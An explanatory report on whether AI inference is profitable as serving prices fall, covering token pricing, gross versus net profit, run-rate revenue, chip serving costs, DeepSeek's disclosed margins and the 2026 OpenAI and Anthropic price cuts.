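# Whether AI inference is profitable as serving prices fall, and what would make investors lose faith in AI revenue

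## What do AI companies sell, and which profits are in question?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more, such as answers, summaries, computer code or the steps of a longer task. AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop these models and earn money by running them for customers. The price of this service has fallen steeply since OpenAI first sold it in 2020, while the labs and their suppliers have spent more and more on the chips that run the models. Whether anyone makes money depends on the company in the supply chain and the measure of profit.

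### Tokens, training and inference

Labs measure what they sell in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a number. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". Labs usually charge a fixed price per token, with a higher rate for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives Anthropic's list price for its model Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, a customer who sends a 2,000-token document and gets back a 500-token summary pays 2 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output.

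Prices vary enormously between models. The data in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) include prices from one cent to $150 per million input tokens. Two models may also split the same page into different numbers of tokens, so the same price per token can produce different bills. Even a single model can split a word in more than one way. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a provider could report "Damascus" as four tokens and charge double, and the customer couldn't prove it.

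Before a lab can sell any tokens, it must train the model by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good. Du puts the cost of training at between $1 million and $400 million per model and treats it as sunk, since the lab has already spent the money however many customers it gets. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. Its costs, mainly chip time and electricity, recur with every request.

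The distinction is clear for a single model but less clear for a company, because models go out of date quickly. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) point out in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months in 2025 before a successor replaced it. A lab that wants to keep its customers has to keep training models, and it needs money from inference to do so. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The work now within reach* that revenue from growing use "funds the next generation of research and infrastructure".

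### Three ways of charging

Software developers mostly pay by the token. Their programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and both the developer's bill and the lab's expense rise with use. Large businesses sometimes sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved API capacity.

Subscribers pay a flat fee. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists Claude Pro, a consumer plan, at $20 a month. The lab's revenue per subscriber is fixed, but its expense depends on how much each subscriber uses the service. At $20 a month, the lab would keep $15 from a subscriber whose requests cost $5 to serve and lose $40 on one whose requests cost $60.

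Advertising is the newest of the three. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), adverts in ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch, and they help pay for the free version. Sevilla and colleagues estimate from press reports that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's spending on inference in 2025.

A cut in the list price per token therefore affects the first kind of revenue directly and the others only indirectly. A lab that keeps its subscription at $20 while its cost per token falls makes more profit on each subscriber, unless subscribers use enough extra tokens to cancel the saving.

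### One dollar along the chain

Labs sit in the middle of a chain of suppliers. An application company often comes between the lab and the end customer. It builds a product, such as a coding assistant, on the lab's model and buys tokens to run it. The lab rents chips from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, or from a neocloud, a company like CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. The cloud company buys the chips, most often from Nvidia. Some companies fill several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own applications, and Google makes applications, models and chips and also runs a cloud.

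The table follows one dollar from a customer down this chain. The split is invented and the cloud company's margin is a guess, but the other three margins are based on reported figures. SaaStr's *Have AI Gross Margins Really Turned the Corner?* cites 2025 data from the investment firm Bessemer, in which the fastest-growing AI application companies kept about 25 percent of revenue after direct costs and steadier ones about 60 percent. For the lab, the table uses 30 percent, which is Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI. For the chip maker, it uses roughly the 74.8 percent reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

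| Company | Receives | Pays to the next company | Other direct costs | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 100 cents | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Lab | 75 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| Cloud or neocloud | 53 | 30 | 13 (buildings, power) | 10 |
| Chip maker | 30 | 8 (to manufacturers) | 0 | 22 |

Every company makes money in this version, before paying for research, sales staff and interest. A price cut at one stage can undo that. If the lab halves its price to stop the application company from moving to a rival, the application company pays 37.5 cents and keeps 62.5, while the lab still owes the cloud 53 cents and loses 15.5. If the lab's price holds but a surplus of chips forces the cloud to cut its rent by 40 percent, the lab keeps 43 of its 75 cents, and the cloud collects 32 cents against costs of 43. Neither change affects the chip maker at first, because the cloud paid it 30 cents when the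 chips were delivered and has to earn that money back over years.

The lab's customers can also lose money. If the application company charges a flat fee and its users use 50% more tokens, it pays the lab $1.12 for every dollar it takes in, while the lab's revenue rises. SaaStr describes coding assistants as especially exposed because their users expect the newest and most expensive model.

Profits are very uneven along the chain. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and Xinhua gives its net profit as $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue. Of Nvidia's data-centre sales, $60.1 billion went to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to AI clouds and to industrial and other business buyers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AI developers' spending can be just as concentrated. The research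 newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that about 81 percent of OpenAI's direct costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which also owns a large stake in OpenAI. Nvidia's profit is weak evidence that its customers' customers are profitable, because it is an expense that companies further up the chain have to recover from users.

### Which profit?

Companies calculate profit in stages, and can make a profit at one stage and a loss at the next. The SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a primer by staff of the US markets regulator, sets out the standard order. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit is gross profit minus the other costs of running the business. Net profit is what remains after accounting for interest, tax, and any gains or losses on financial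 items.

Many companies also publish an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out expenses that management considers unrepresentative, often including share-based pay. No standard specifies which expenses to exclude, so readers have to check how each company defines the measure.

This example covers one year at an invented lab. Companies normally show the adjusted figure separately, but here it appears in sequence to make the steps visible.

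| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 |
| Cost of serving paying users | −400 |
| Cost of serving free users | −200 |
| Gross profit | 400 |
| Training and research | −250 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | −120 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 30 |
| Pay in shares | −130 |
| Operating loss | −100 |
| Interest and revaluation of debt | −300 |
| Net loss | −400 |

Serving is profitable at this lab. Each dollar of revenue costs 60 cents to deliver, so the gross margin is 40 percent. The company still has a net loss of $400 million for the year, but a spokesman could truthfully announce a profit of $30 million by citing a different line of the income statement.

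Gross margin also depends on how a company classifies its costs. If the lab counted the $200 million it spends on free users as marketing, because it finds subscribers through the free version, its gross margin would rise from 40 to 60 percent with no change in operating profit. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the $2 billion reported for OpenAI's sales and marketing in the first half of 2025 included the cost of running the model for free users. They count that cost as inference in their own estimate, which puts OpenAI's gross margin at about 30 percent for the months when GPT-5 was its leading model. By the same estimate, the company roughly broke even after salaries and marketing but made a substantial loss after research and development.

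Anthropic's 2026 results show how much adjusted operating profit, operating profit and net profit can differ. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted operating profit of somewhat under $2 billion, a margin of 11 percent. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In the first half of the year, a non-cash charge accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with that of its shares and had to record the increase as a loss, so its net loss grew as investors valued the company more highly.

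Gross margin is the closest thing to a direct measure of whether inference is profitable, while net profit is a poor guide. Sevilla and colleagues think gross margin may also better predict a fast-growing company's long-run profit, because marketing spending tends to grow more slowly than revenue. That reasoning doesn't apply to training costs, which so far have grown along with the business. Operating profit matters more for a lab's survival, since it subtracts the cost of staying competitive.

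### Annualised revenue

Labs often announce revenue as a run rate, an annualised figure that extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day over twelve months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 would correspond to a little over $4 billion a month, but the company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some companies annualise bookings, meaning orders, instead of revenue.

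When a business is growing fast, its annualised run rate is well above the revenue it has actually taken in. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate of over $20 billion, according to figures collected by Sevilla and colleagues, but its revenue for the whole year was about $13 billion. A short burst of sales can also distort the run rate. OpenAI's advertising business had a run rate of $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping day, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

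Revenue is also hard to compare between labs because they account differently for sales through a cloud company's marketplace. In an example from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, a customer buys $1 of tokens this way. OpenAI records its own cut, about 20 cents, as revenue, while Anthropic records the whole dollar and lists the cloud's share as a sales and marketing cost. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, also found Anthropic's treatment in the company's stock market prospectus. US accounting rules permit both methods. Anthropic's makes revenue look larger, and the cloud's share reduces its operating margin but not its gross margin.

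### Two meanings of a falling price

People who doubt that AI inference is profitable often say that serving prices are falling faster than hardware costs. This claim has two meanings, which lead to opposite conclusions.

"Serving price" can mean what customers pay per million tokens or what the provider spends to serve them. Suppose an hour of chip time costs 10 percent less than it did a year ago. If customers now pay half as much per million tokens, and the lab gets the same number of tokens out of each hour, its revenue per hour has fallen by half and its expense by only a tenth. If instead the lab's own spending per million tokens has halved, it must be getting 1.8 times as many tokens out of each hour, which is a large improvement. Both can happen in the same year, and the effect on profit then depends on their relative size.

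Published work uses "cost" for both what buyers pay and what providers spend to serve them. Du reports a 99.3 percent "cost reduction" at equal quality between early 2023 and late 2025, but calculates it from the prices that providers charge, so the figure doesn't show what happened to their margins. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that "the costs of AI" will keep going down, but that customers' total spending must rise for the companies to become profitable. The point about spending concerns sales volume, which neither meaning of "cost" covers. A lab can make up for a lower price if it sells enough additional tokens for more than they cost to produce.

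From here on, "serving price" means what the customer pays per million tokens, and "serving cost" means what the provider spends to process them. "Hardware cost" means the price of an hour of chip time, whether the provider rents or owns the chip.

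## What does it cost to generate a token?

Most of a provider's serving cost is chip time. For each request, the chip first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. Generation uses the chip far less efficiently, and much of the engineering behind cheap inference is meant to compensate for that.

### Reading and writing

A model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters, stored in the chip's memory. To process a token, the chip moves the parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits and does about two operations with each.

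The chip first processes the prompt, in a phase called prefill. Because it has all of the prompt's tokens at once, it can process thousands of them in a single pass. It fetches each parameter once per pass and uses it for every token, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. The chip also stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it can use them for later tokens without processing the earlier ones again.

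Generating the answer, a phase called decode, takes many passes because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the parameters again, read the KV cache for the whole conversation and add an entry to it.

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch, puts the peak capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip at 3.3 terabytes of memory reads and 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. To generate one token for a single user, eight H100s sharing the model therefore need about 5.3 milliseconds to read the parameters but only 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, limits how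 fast the model can write.

This is why output tokens cost more than input tokens. Erdil expects prefill, which processes the input, to use at least half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, compared with about 17 percent for decode, which generates the output, in one typical setup. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output. Claude Fable 5.1's list price for input is one fifth of its price for output.

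### Sharing chips between users

Providers make decode cheaper by batching, which means the chips read the parameters once and use them to generate the next token for many users. In Erdil's simplest equation, each step takes as long as the slower of two tasks, reading the parameters or doing the arithmetic. The reading time is fixed, while the arithmetic time grows with the number of users. For the eight H100s above, the two times are equal at about 300 users, and up to that point an extra user adds no time. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost falls from about $24 per million tokens with one user to 8 cents with 300.

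Real systems don't reach this ideal because the chips have to read each user's KV cache separately and exchange results with each other. As the batch grows, each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

The table combines benchmarks of this trade-off from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The figures come from *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, which cover two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Users get faster answers as the columns move from left to right. The rows use different models and speeds, so figures can be compared only within a row.

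| Model and chips | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on Nvidia GB200s: cost per million tokens | $0.057 | $0.085 | $0.989 |
| Simultaneous requests | 9,943 | 1,815 | 41 |
| R1 on Nvidia H100s: cost per million tokens | $0.59 | $1.45 | $2.18 |
| Simultaneous requests | 95 | 31 | 16 |

Providers sell different points on this curve as separate products. According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, Anthropic offers a version of Claude that runs at about 2.5 times the speed for three times the price. At the other extreme, OpenAI and Google offer services for work that can wait up to 24 hours.

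### Why cached input is cheap

Many requests begin with text that the provider's chips have already processed. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, typically gets the full history again at every step. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous step, the chips can load it and skip most of the prefill.

The discount for cached input can be very large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices per million tokens as $0.15 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.60 for output. If an agent sends 100,000 tokens of history and 1,000 new tokens, and the model writes 500, the customer pays 0.075 cents when the history is cached. Without the cache, the same step costs about 1.5 cents, or about 20 times as much.

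The provider still has to store the caches. *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* reports that DeepSeek uses about 100 pebibytes of storage for them, and keeps agent caches for three days and chatbot caches for seven.

Caching also saves only the prefill. During decode, the chips still have to read the stored results for every token they write. Erdil calculates this cost for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation therefore has a 36-gigabyte cache, and reading it costs $6.06 per million output tokens on H100s at $2 an hour. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, because every conversation has its own cache.

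Developers have responded by redesigning the models. Erdil gives about 60 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, a sixth of Mistral's figure. *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, gives about 890 bytes per token for the main cache of V4.1-Flash.

### The serving cost formula

All of this fits into one formula:

**serving cost = hardware cost per hour / (throughput × utilisation)**

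Throughput here is the number of tokens the chips can produce per hour when fully loaded, and utilisation is the share of time they spend on paid work. Eight chips at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour. If they produce 20 million tokens in that hour at full utilisation, the serving cost is $1.20 per million tokens. At 50% utilisation, they produce 10 million tokens, and the cost rises to $2.40 per million.

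Hardware cost depends heavily on the contract. In February 2026, mlechner found an H100 at $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon's cloud, and estimated a little over $1 an hour for a three-year reservation with a neocloud. SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2026 that the chip costs $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns it. But the customer pays for a reserved chip even when it is idle. A chip reserved for $1 an hour but busy only 15 percent of the time costs almost as much per useful hour as the on-demand one.

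Keeping chips busy is hard because demand rises and falls over the day, and a provider needs enough chips for the peak. mlechner argues that this gives labs an advantage, since they can fill quiet hours with training and research. A platform that serves many models can partly balance the peaks of one against the lulls of another. A company that runs a single model for its own staff has little other use for its chips at night. Pricing can also help even out demand. DeepSeek decided in mid-2026 to double its API prices at peak hours, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the scheme to electricity markets.

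Software improvements can raise throughput without new hardware. When DeepSeek released V4, it ran badly on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, but AMD's engineers raised its performance more than a hundredfold within 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. Most software gains are far smaller, because few start from such a poor baseline.

### Erdil's model of cost and speed

Because of batching, the cost of serving a language model depends on the speed at which it generates tokens. Erdil built a mathematical model that calculates the lowest possible cost at each speed from the language model's design and the chip's specifications.

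The calculation covers many combinations of chip count, batch size and ways to divide the work. For each one, it adds the time chips spend communicating to the longer of their memory-read and arithmetic times. It assumes that chips reach 70 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their peak bandwidth, and prices chip time at $2 per H100-hour. The combinations that no other beats on both cost and speed form a curve. The table shows one point on the curve for each of four models.

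| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

The GPT-4 row relies on an unofficial 2023 account of the model's design. All four rows assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Erdil finds that this can halve the time per token at the same cost.

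A provider can read parameters faster by spreading them over more chips, but the chips then spend more time waiting for each other. At high speeds and with short prompts, these delays limit speed more than bandwidth does, and doubling the bandwidth would cut the time per token by at most about 20 percent. Larger models are also slower, but the slowdown is less than proportional to their size. A conventional model with four times the parameters runs at about half the speed.

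Erdil compared the results with 2024 market data. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and charged 90 cents per million tokens. The speed was within a factor of two of the maximum in a simplified version of Erdil's model, and the price was less than twice the estimated cost of renting the chips. The full version could explain the leading provider's speed only when it included speculative decoding.

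Erdil's claim that the model makes accurate predictions without any fitting to data holds for the curves but not for the points in the table. Those points depend on how much customers value speed, and Erdil chose that value to match the market. The fit is still good enough to help estimate profit. If prices were less than twice the chip rental at near-ideal efficiency, these providers had gross margins below 50 percent, and idle chips would have reduced those margins further.

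### Very long answers

The KV cache grows with every token the model writes, so the last tokens of a long answer take longer to generate than the first. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this costs by making open-weight models continue their answers for up to a million tokens.

They found that the time to generate an answer has one part that grows in proportion to the answer's length and another that grows with the square of the length. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on four Nvidia A800 chips, the first part is 5.7 milliseconds per token. The second is negligible for short answers but equals the first at about a million tokens, where each takes roughly an hour and a half. Generating a million tokens took 1.8 times as long as predicted by scaling up the time for 131,000 tokens in proportion to length.

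Revenue, however, grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Feng and colleagues derive a break-even output rate by dividing the server's cost per second by the price per token. At a price of $2 per million output tokens, the eight-chip server from the earlier example, which costs $24 an hour, has to generate 12 million tokens an hour, or about 3,300 per second, to cover its cost.

In one experiment, researchers sent 1,000 requests at once to a 72-billion-parameter model on eight A800 GPUs, and made 11 of the answers extremely long. The server generated about 3,700 tokens per second during the 105 seconds it took to handle the normal requests. Only the 11 long answers were then left, and it generated about 130 tokens per second for three hours. If the server cost $24 an hour, the cost per million tokens would have risen from $1.80 to about $51.

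Batching also helps less as answers get longer. Processing 64 requests at once instead of one raised the smaller model's throughput 42-fold for answers of 2,000 tokens, but only 22.5-fold for answers of 32,000.

The three unprofitable hours depended on no new requests arriving. When Feng and colleagues kept normal requests coming in a lightly loaded test, the server completed them as fast as they arrived, and a provider could have earned money from them. Such long answers are also rare. In one large collection of chatbot conversations, 99 percent of answers had fewer than 1,600 tokens, and even in collections of step-by-step reasoning, 99 percent had fewer than about 22,500. At 5,000 tokens, reading the cache takes about 0.5 percent of the writing time. The effect should be much weaker for newer designs, because the 72-billion-parameter model stores about 328 kilobytes per token, hundreds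 of times as much as V4.1-Flash.

### DeepSeek's published figures

Providers rarely publish what serving costs them. DeepSeek did in early 2025, when it reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent on one day of running its V3 and R1 models. The table shows the revenue recalculated from the token counts given by The Decoder and the R1 prices in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

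| Type of token | Billions of tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,923 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,133 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $561,976 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, so the figures agree. It put the cost at $87,072, the price of renting 1,814 chips for 24 hours at $2 an hour each. The difference between the total and the cost is 545 percent of the cost, or a gross margin of 84.5 percent. The serving cost was 11 cents per million tokens of all kinds, or 52 cents per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output.

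The revenue was hypothetical, because DeepSeek calculated it as if every token were billed at R1's rates. DeepSeek cautioned that its real revenue was significantly lower, as The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* noted. Analytics Vidhya lists three reasons: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5 percent of the hypothetical revenue to cover the chip rental.

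The cost figure is also favourable to DeepSeek because it covers chip rental but not research or staff, and counts chips only while they were serving. DeepSeek moved chips to research and training at night, according to The Decoder. It used up to 278 eight-chip machines at once, and renting all of them for 24 hours would have cost $106,752, still leaving a theoretical margin of 81 percent.

An outside team came close to DeepSeek's throughput on 96 H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-chip machine and a cost of 20 cents per million output tokens, which corresponds to $2 per chip-hour with no idle time. DeepSeek's low serving cost was therefore technically plausible, whatever its actual revenue.

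DeepSeek published newer figures in October 2026, along with the software that runs its service. According to 卜, one cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day with V4.1-Flash and brings in $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices, though this revenue is again theoretical. 腾讯科技 points out that DeepSeek didn't fully disclose the cluster's hardware, its costs or the share of traffic that customers pay for.

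Outsiders quickly used the $38 to estimate a profit margin. 龙 reports in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* that an investment researcher who posts as Zephyr put it at 84 to 96 percent, after subtracting a chip cost of $1.50 to $6 an hour. Zephyr also calculated that a chip could bring in about $49 an hour under ideal conditions, if 97 percent of tokens were cached input, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output. This assumes that cached input takes no chip time. Output would provide about half of the revenue in that mix, so the $49 estimate is very sensitive to the assumed shares. The estimate also leaves out the storage for the caches.

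### Is inference obviously profitable?

Goedecke argues in *AI inference is obviously profitable* that simple arithmetic is enough to show that inference makes money. His example is a 70-billion-parameter model running on four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and generating 2 million tokens an hour. Electricity costs about 13 cents an hour, and he allows the same again for cooling. The total is about 26 cents an hour, or 13 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI charges $4.50 per million for its small model GPT-5.4-mini.

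If electricity were the only expense, the gross margin at that price would be 97 percent. Goedecke also adds $20,000 for each chip, spread over five years, which brings the total to about a dollar. The table adds interest at 10 percent a year on the average unpaid balance of $40,000, and then shows the result if the chips are in use only half the time.

| Costs included | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin at $4.50 |
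|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | $0.13 | 97% |
| Plus chips, always busy | $1.04 | 77% |
| Plus interest | $1.27 | 72% |
| The same, with chips busy half the time | $2.41 | 46% |

Interest alone costs more than electricity and cooling together, and a shorter useful life for the chips would raise the cost further. The calculation still omits the rest of the server, networking, the building and staff. The margin remains positive throughout, which supports Goedecke's conclusion, but this result depends much less on cheap electricity than on the price of the chips, how busy they are and whether GPT-5.4-mini resembles a 70-billion-parameter model. Goedecke acknowledges that nobody outside the labs knows how large their models are.

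His other argument avoids that problem. Any company can serve DeepSeek's open-weight models, so competition should push their price close to the serving cost. Output from V4 Pro sells for about 87 cents per million tokens, which suggests that serving even a large model is cheap compared with what the leading labs charge. This assumes that providers aren't selling below cost to win customers. It also implies that they make little profit, since their prices are close to their costs.

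Goedecke applies his claim only to tokens that customers pay for individually. He thinks the labs' nearly unlimited subscriptions almost certainly lose money, because the same use of Anthropic's coding tool would cost ten times as much through the API.

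## How fast are serving prices falling, and why?

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen several-fold a year since 2023. List prices have fallen more slowly, and the best available model has sometimes cost more than the one before it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made unusually large price cuts, and efficiency gains explain only part of them.

### Four measures of price

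The simplest way to measure serving prices is to track a model's list price. Labs tend not to change it after launch, according to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, and often release a cheaper successor instead. Researchers therefore also track the lowest price of any model that reaches a given test score.

Customers usually care more about the price of a finished task than the price per token. The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculates it as the price of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts.

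Average revenue per token is a provider's revenue divided by the number of tokens it sells. It changes when customers move between cheap and expensive models, even if every list price stays the same.

In this invented example, a company pays a lab for an agent that fixes software bugs. In the first year, the agent uses the lab's best model. By the second year, the lab has cut that model's price and released a smaller model that is just as good, and the company switches to the smaller one. It writes more before it reaches an answer, so each bug takes more tokens. For simplicity, all tokens cost the same.

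| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the old model, per million tokens | $10 | $8 | −20% |
| Lowest price for the old model's ability | $10 | $4 | −60% |
| Tokens per bug | 2 million | 3 million | +50% |
| Price of fixing one bug | $20 | $12 | −40% |
| Bugs fixed | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Company's bill | $2,000 | $3,600 | +80% |
| Lab's average revenue per million tokens | $10 | $4 | −60% |

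The list price, the price of a given level of ability and the price per bug all fall, but the company's bill rises because it has three times as many bugs fixed. The lab sells 900 million tokens instead of 200 million, and its profit depends on how much the extra 700 million cost to serve.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it uses more tokens. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6, at the same price per token. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, reproduces figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark cost $5,324 to run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $8,708 with Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus's list price was 60 percent lower.

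### What the price studies measured

Du fitted trends to about 60 prices that seven labs charged between 2020 and early 2026. The study sorts models into three tiers by input price: economy models cost less than $0.50 per million tokens, mid-tier models up to $5 and flagships more than that. In each tier, Du assumes that the price falls by a constant percentage each year:

**P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt)**

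Here P₀ is the starting price, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time the price takes to halve, is ln 2 / λ.

| Tier | Number of prices | Period | Half-life | Fall per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | Dec 2022 – Mar 2026 | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.19 |
| Mid-tier | 25 | Jun 2020 – Dec 2025 | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.31 |
| Flagship | 12 | Mar 2024 – Jan 2026 | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.03 |

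R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve explains. It is 3 percent for the flagship tier, so that tier's half-life means very little. Even in the other two tiers, time explains less than half of the variation.

Du attributes the flagship prices to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI launched the first, o1-preview, in 2024 at $15 per million input tokens, when Du's average for other models was 18 cents. Across four quarters, reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. But DeepSeek's R1 came out in early 2025 at 55 cents, about half the average for other models that quarter. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive.

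Du's tier definitions also produce part of this pattern, because a flagship that gets cheap enough stops counting as one. In November 2025 Anthropic cut Opus prices by two-thirds, The Decoder reported, which would take the $15 in Du's data to $5, a mid-tier price. Du also applies the tier limits inconsistently. The study lists GPT-4, which cost $30 at launch, as a flagship, but also uses it to illustrate the mid-tier's decline to $2 for GPT-4.1 two years later. Counting GPT-4 among the flagships would have shown flagship prices falling faster.

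Still, labs keep adding more expensive models at the top of their lineups. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 for input, twice the price of Opus.

Studies that hold ability fixed find a much faster decline. For six benchmarks, Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores fell. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025. The fastest drops came in the final year, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

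Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of passing two mathematics tests fell 24.5-fold a year for one and 3.2-fold for the other. In a separate commentary, Epoch AI estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year and warns that benchmarks may exaggerate even this. Many cheap models are trained to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability suggests.

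The 99.3 percent fall in price that Du reports at equal quality works out to about 6-fold a year. The half-life of 1.10 years for the price of a model tier works out to only 1.9-fold a year. The two results are compatible because a tier's price falls only when labs charge less for that class of model, while the price of a fixed ability also falls whenever cheap models improve.

All of these series end before the summer of 2026, when the largest recent cuts began.

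### The 2026 price cuts

OpenAI announced the first cuts on July 30, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 family had three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest. The table gives prices per million tokens before and after each cut. The prices come mainly from the labs' own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price lists. Earlier prices and most of the dates come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). The last row comes from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

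| Date in 2026 | Model | Compared with | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Same model | $1 to $0.20 | $6 to $1.20 | $0.10 to $0.02 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Same model | $2.50 to $2 | $15 to $12 | $0.25 to $0.20 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same model | $5 to $4 | $30 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | $10, unchanged | $50, unchanged | $1 to $0.25 |
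| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | $5 to $4 | $25 to $20 | $0.50 to $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 to $2 | $20 to $10 | $0.40 to $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 to $0.10 | $1.20 to $0.50 | $0.02 to $0.01 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | $2, unchanged | $10, unchanged | $0.20 to $0.10 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 to $1 | $12 to $5 | $0.20 to $0.05 |
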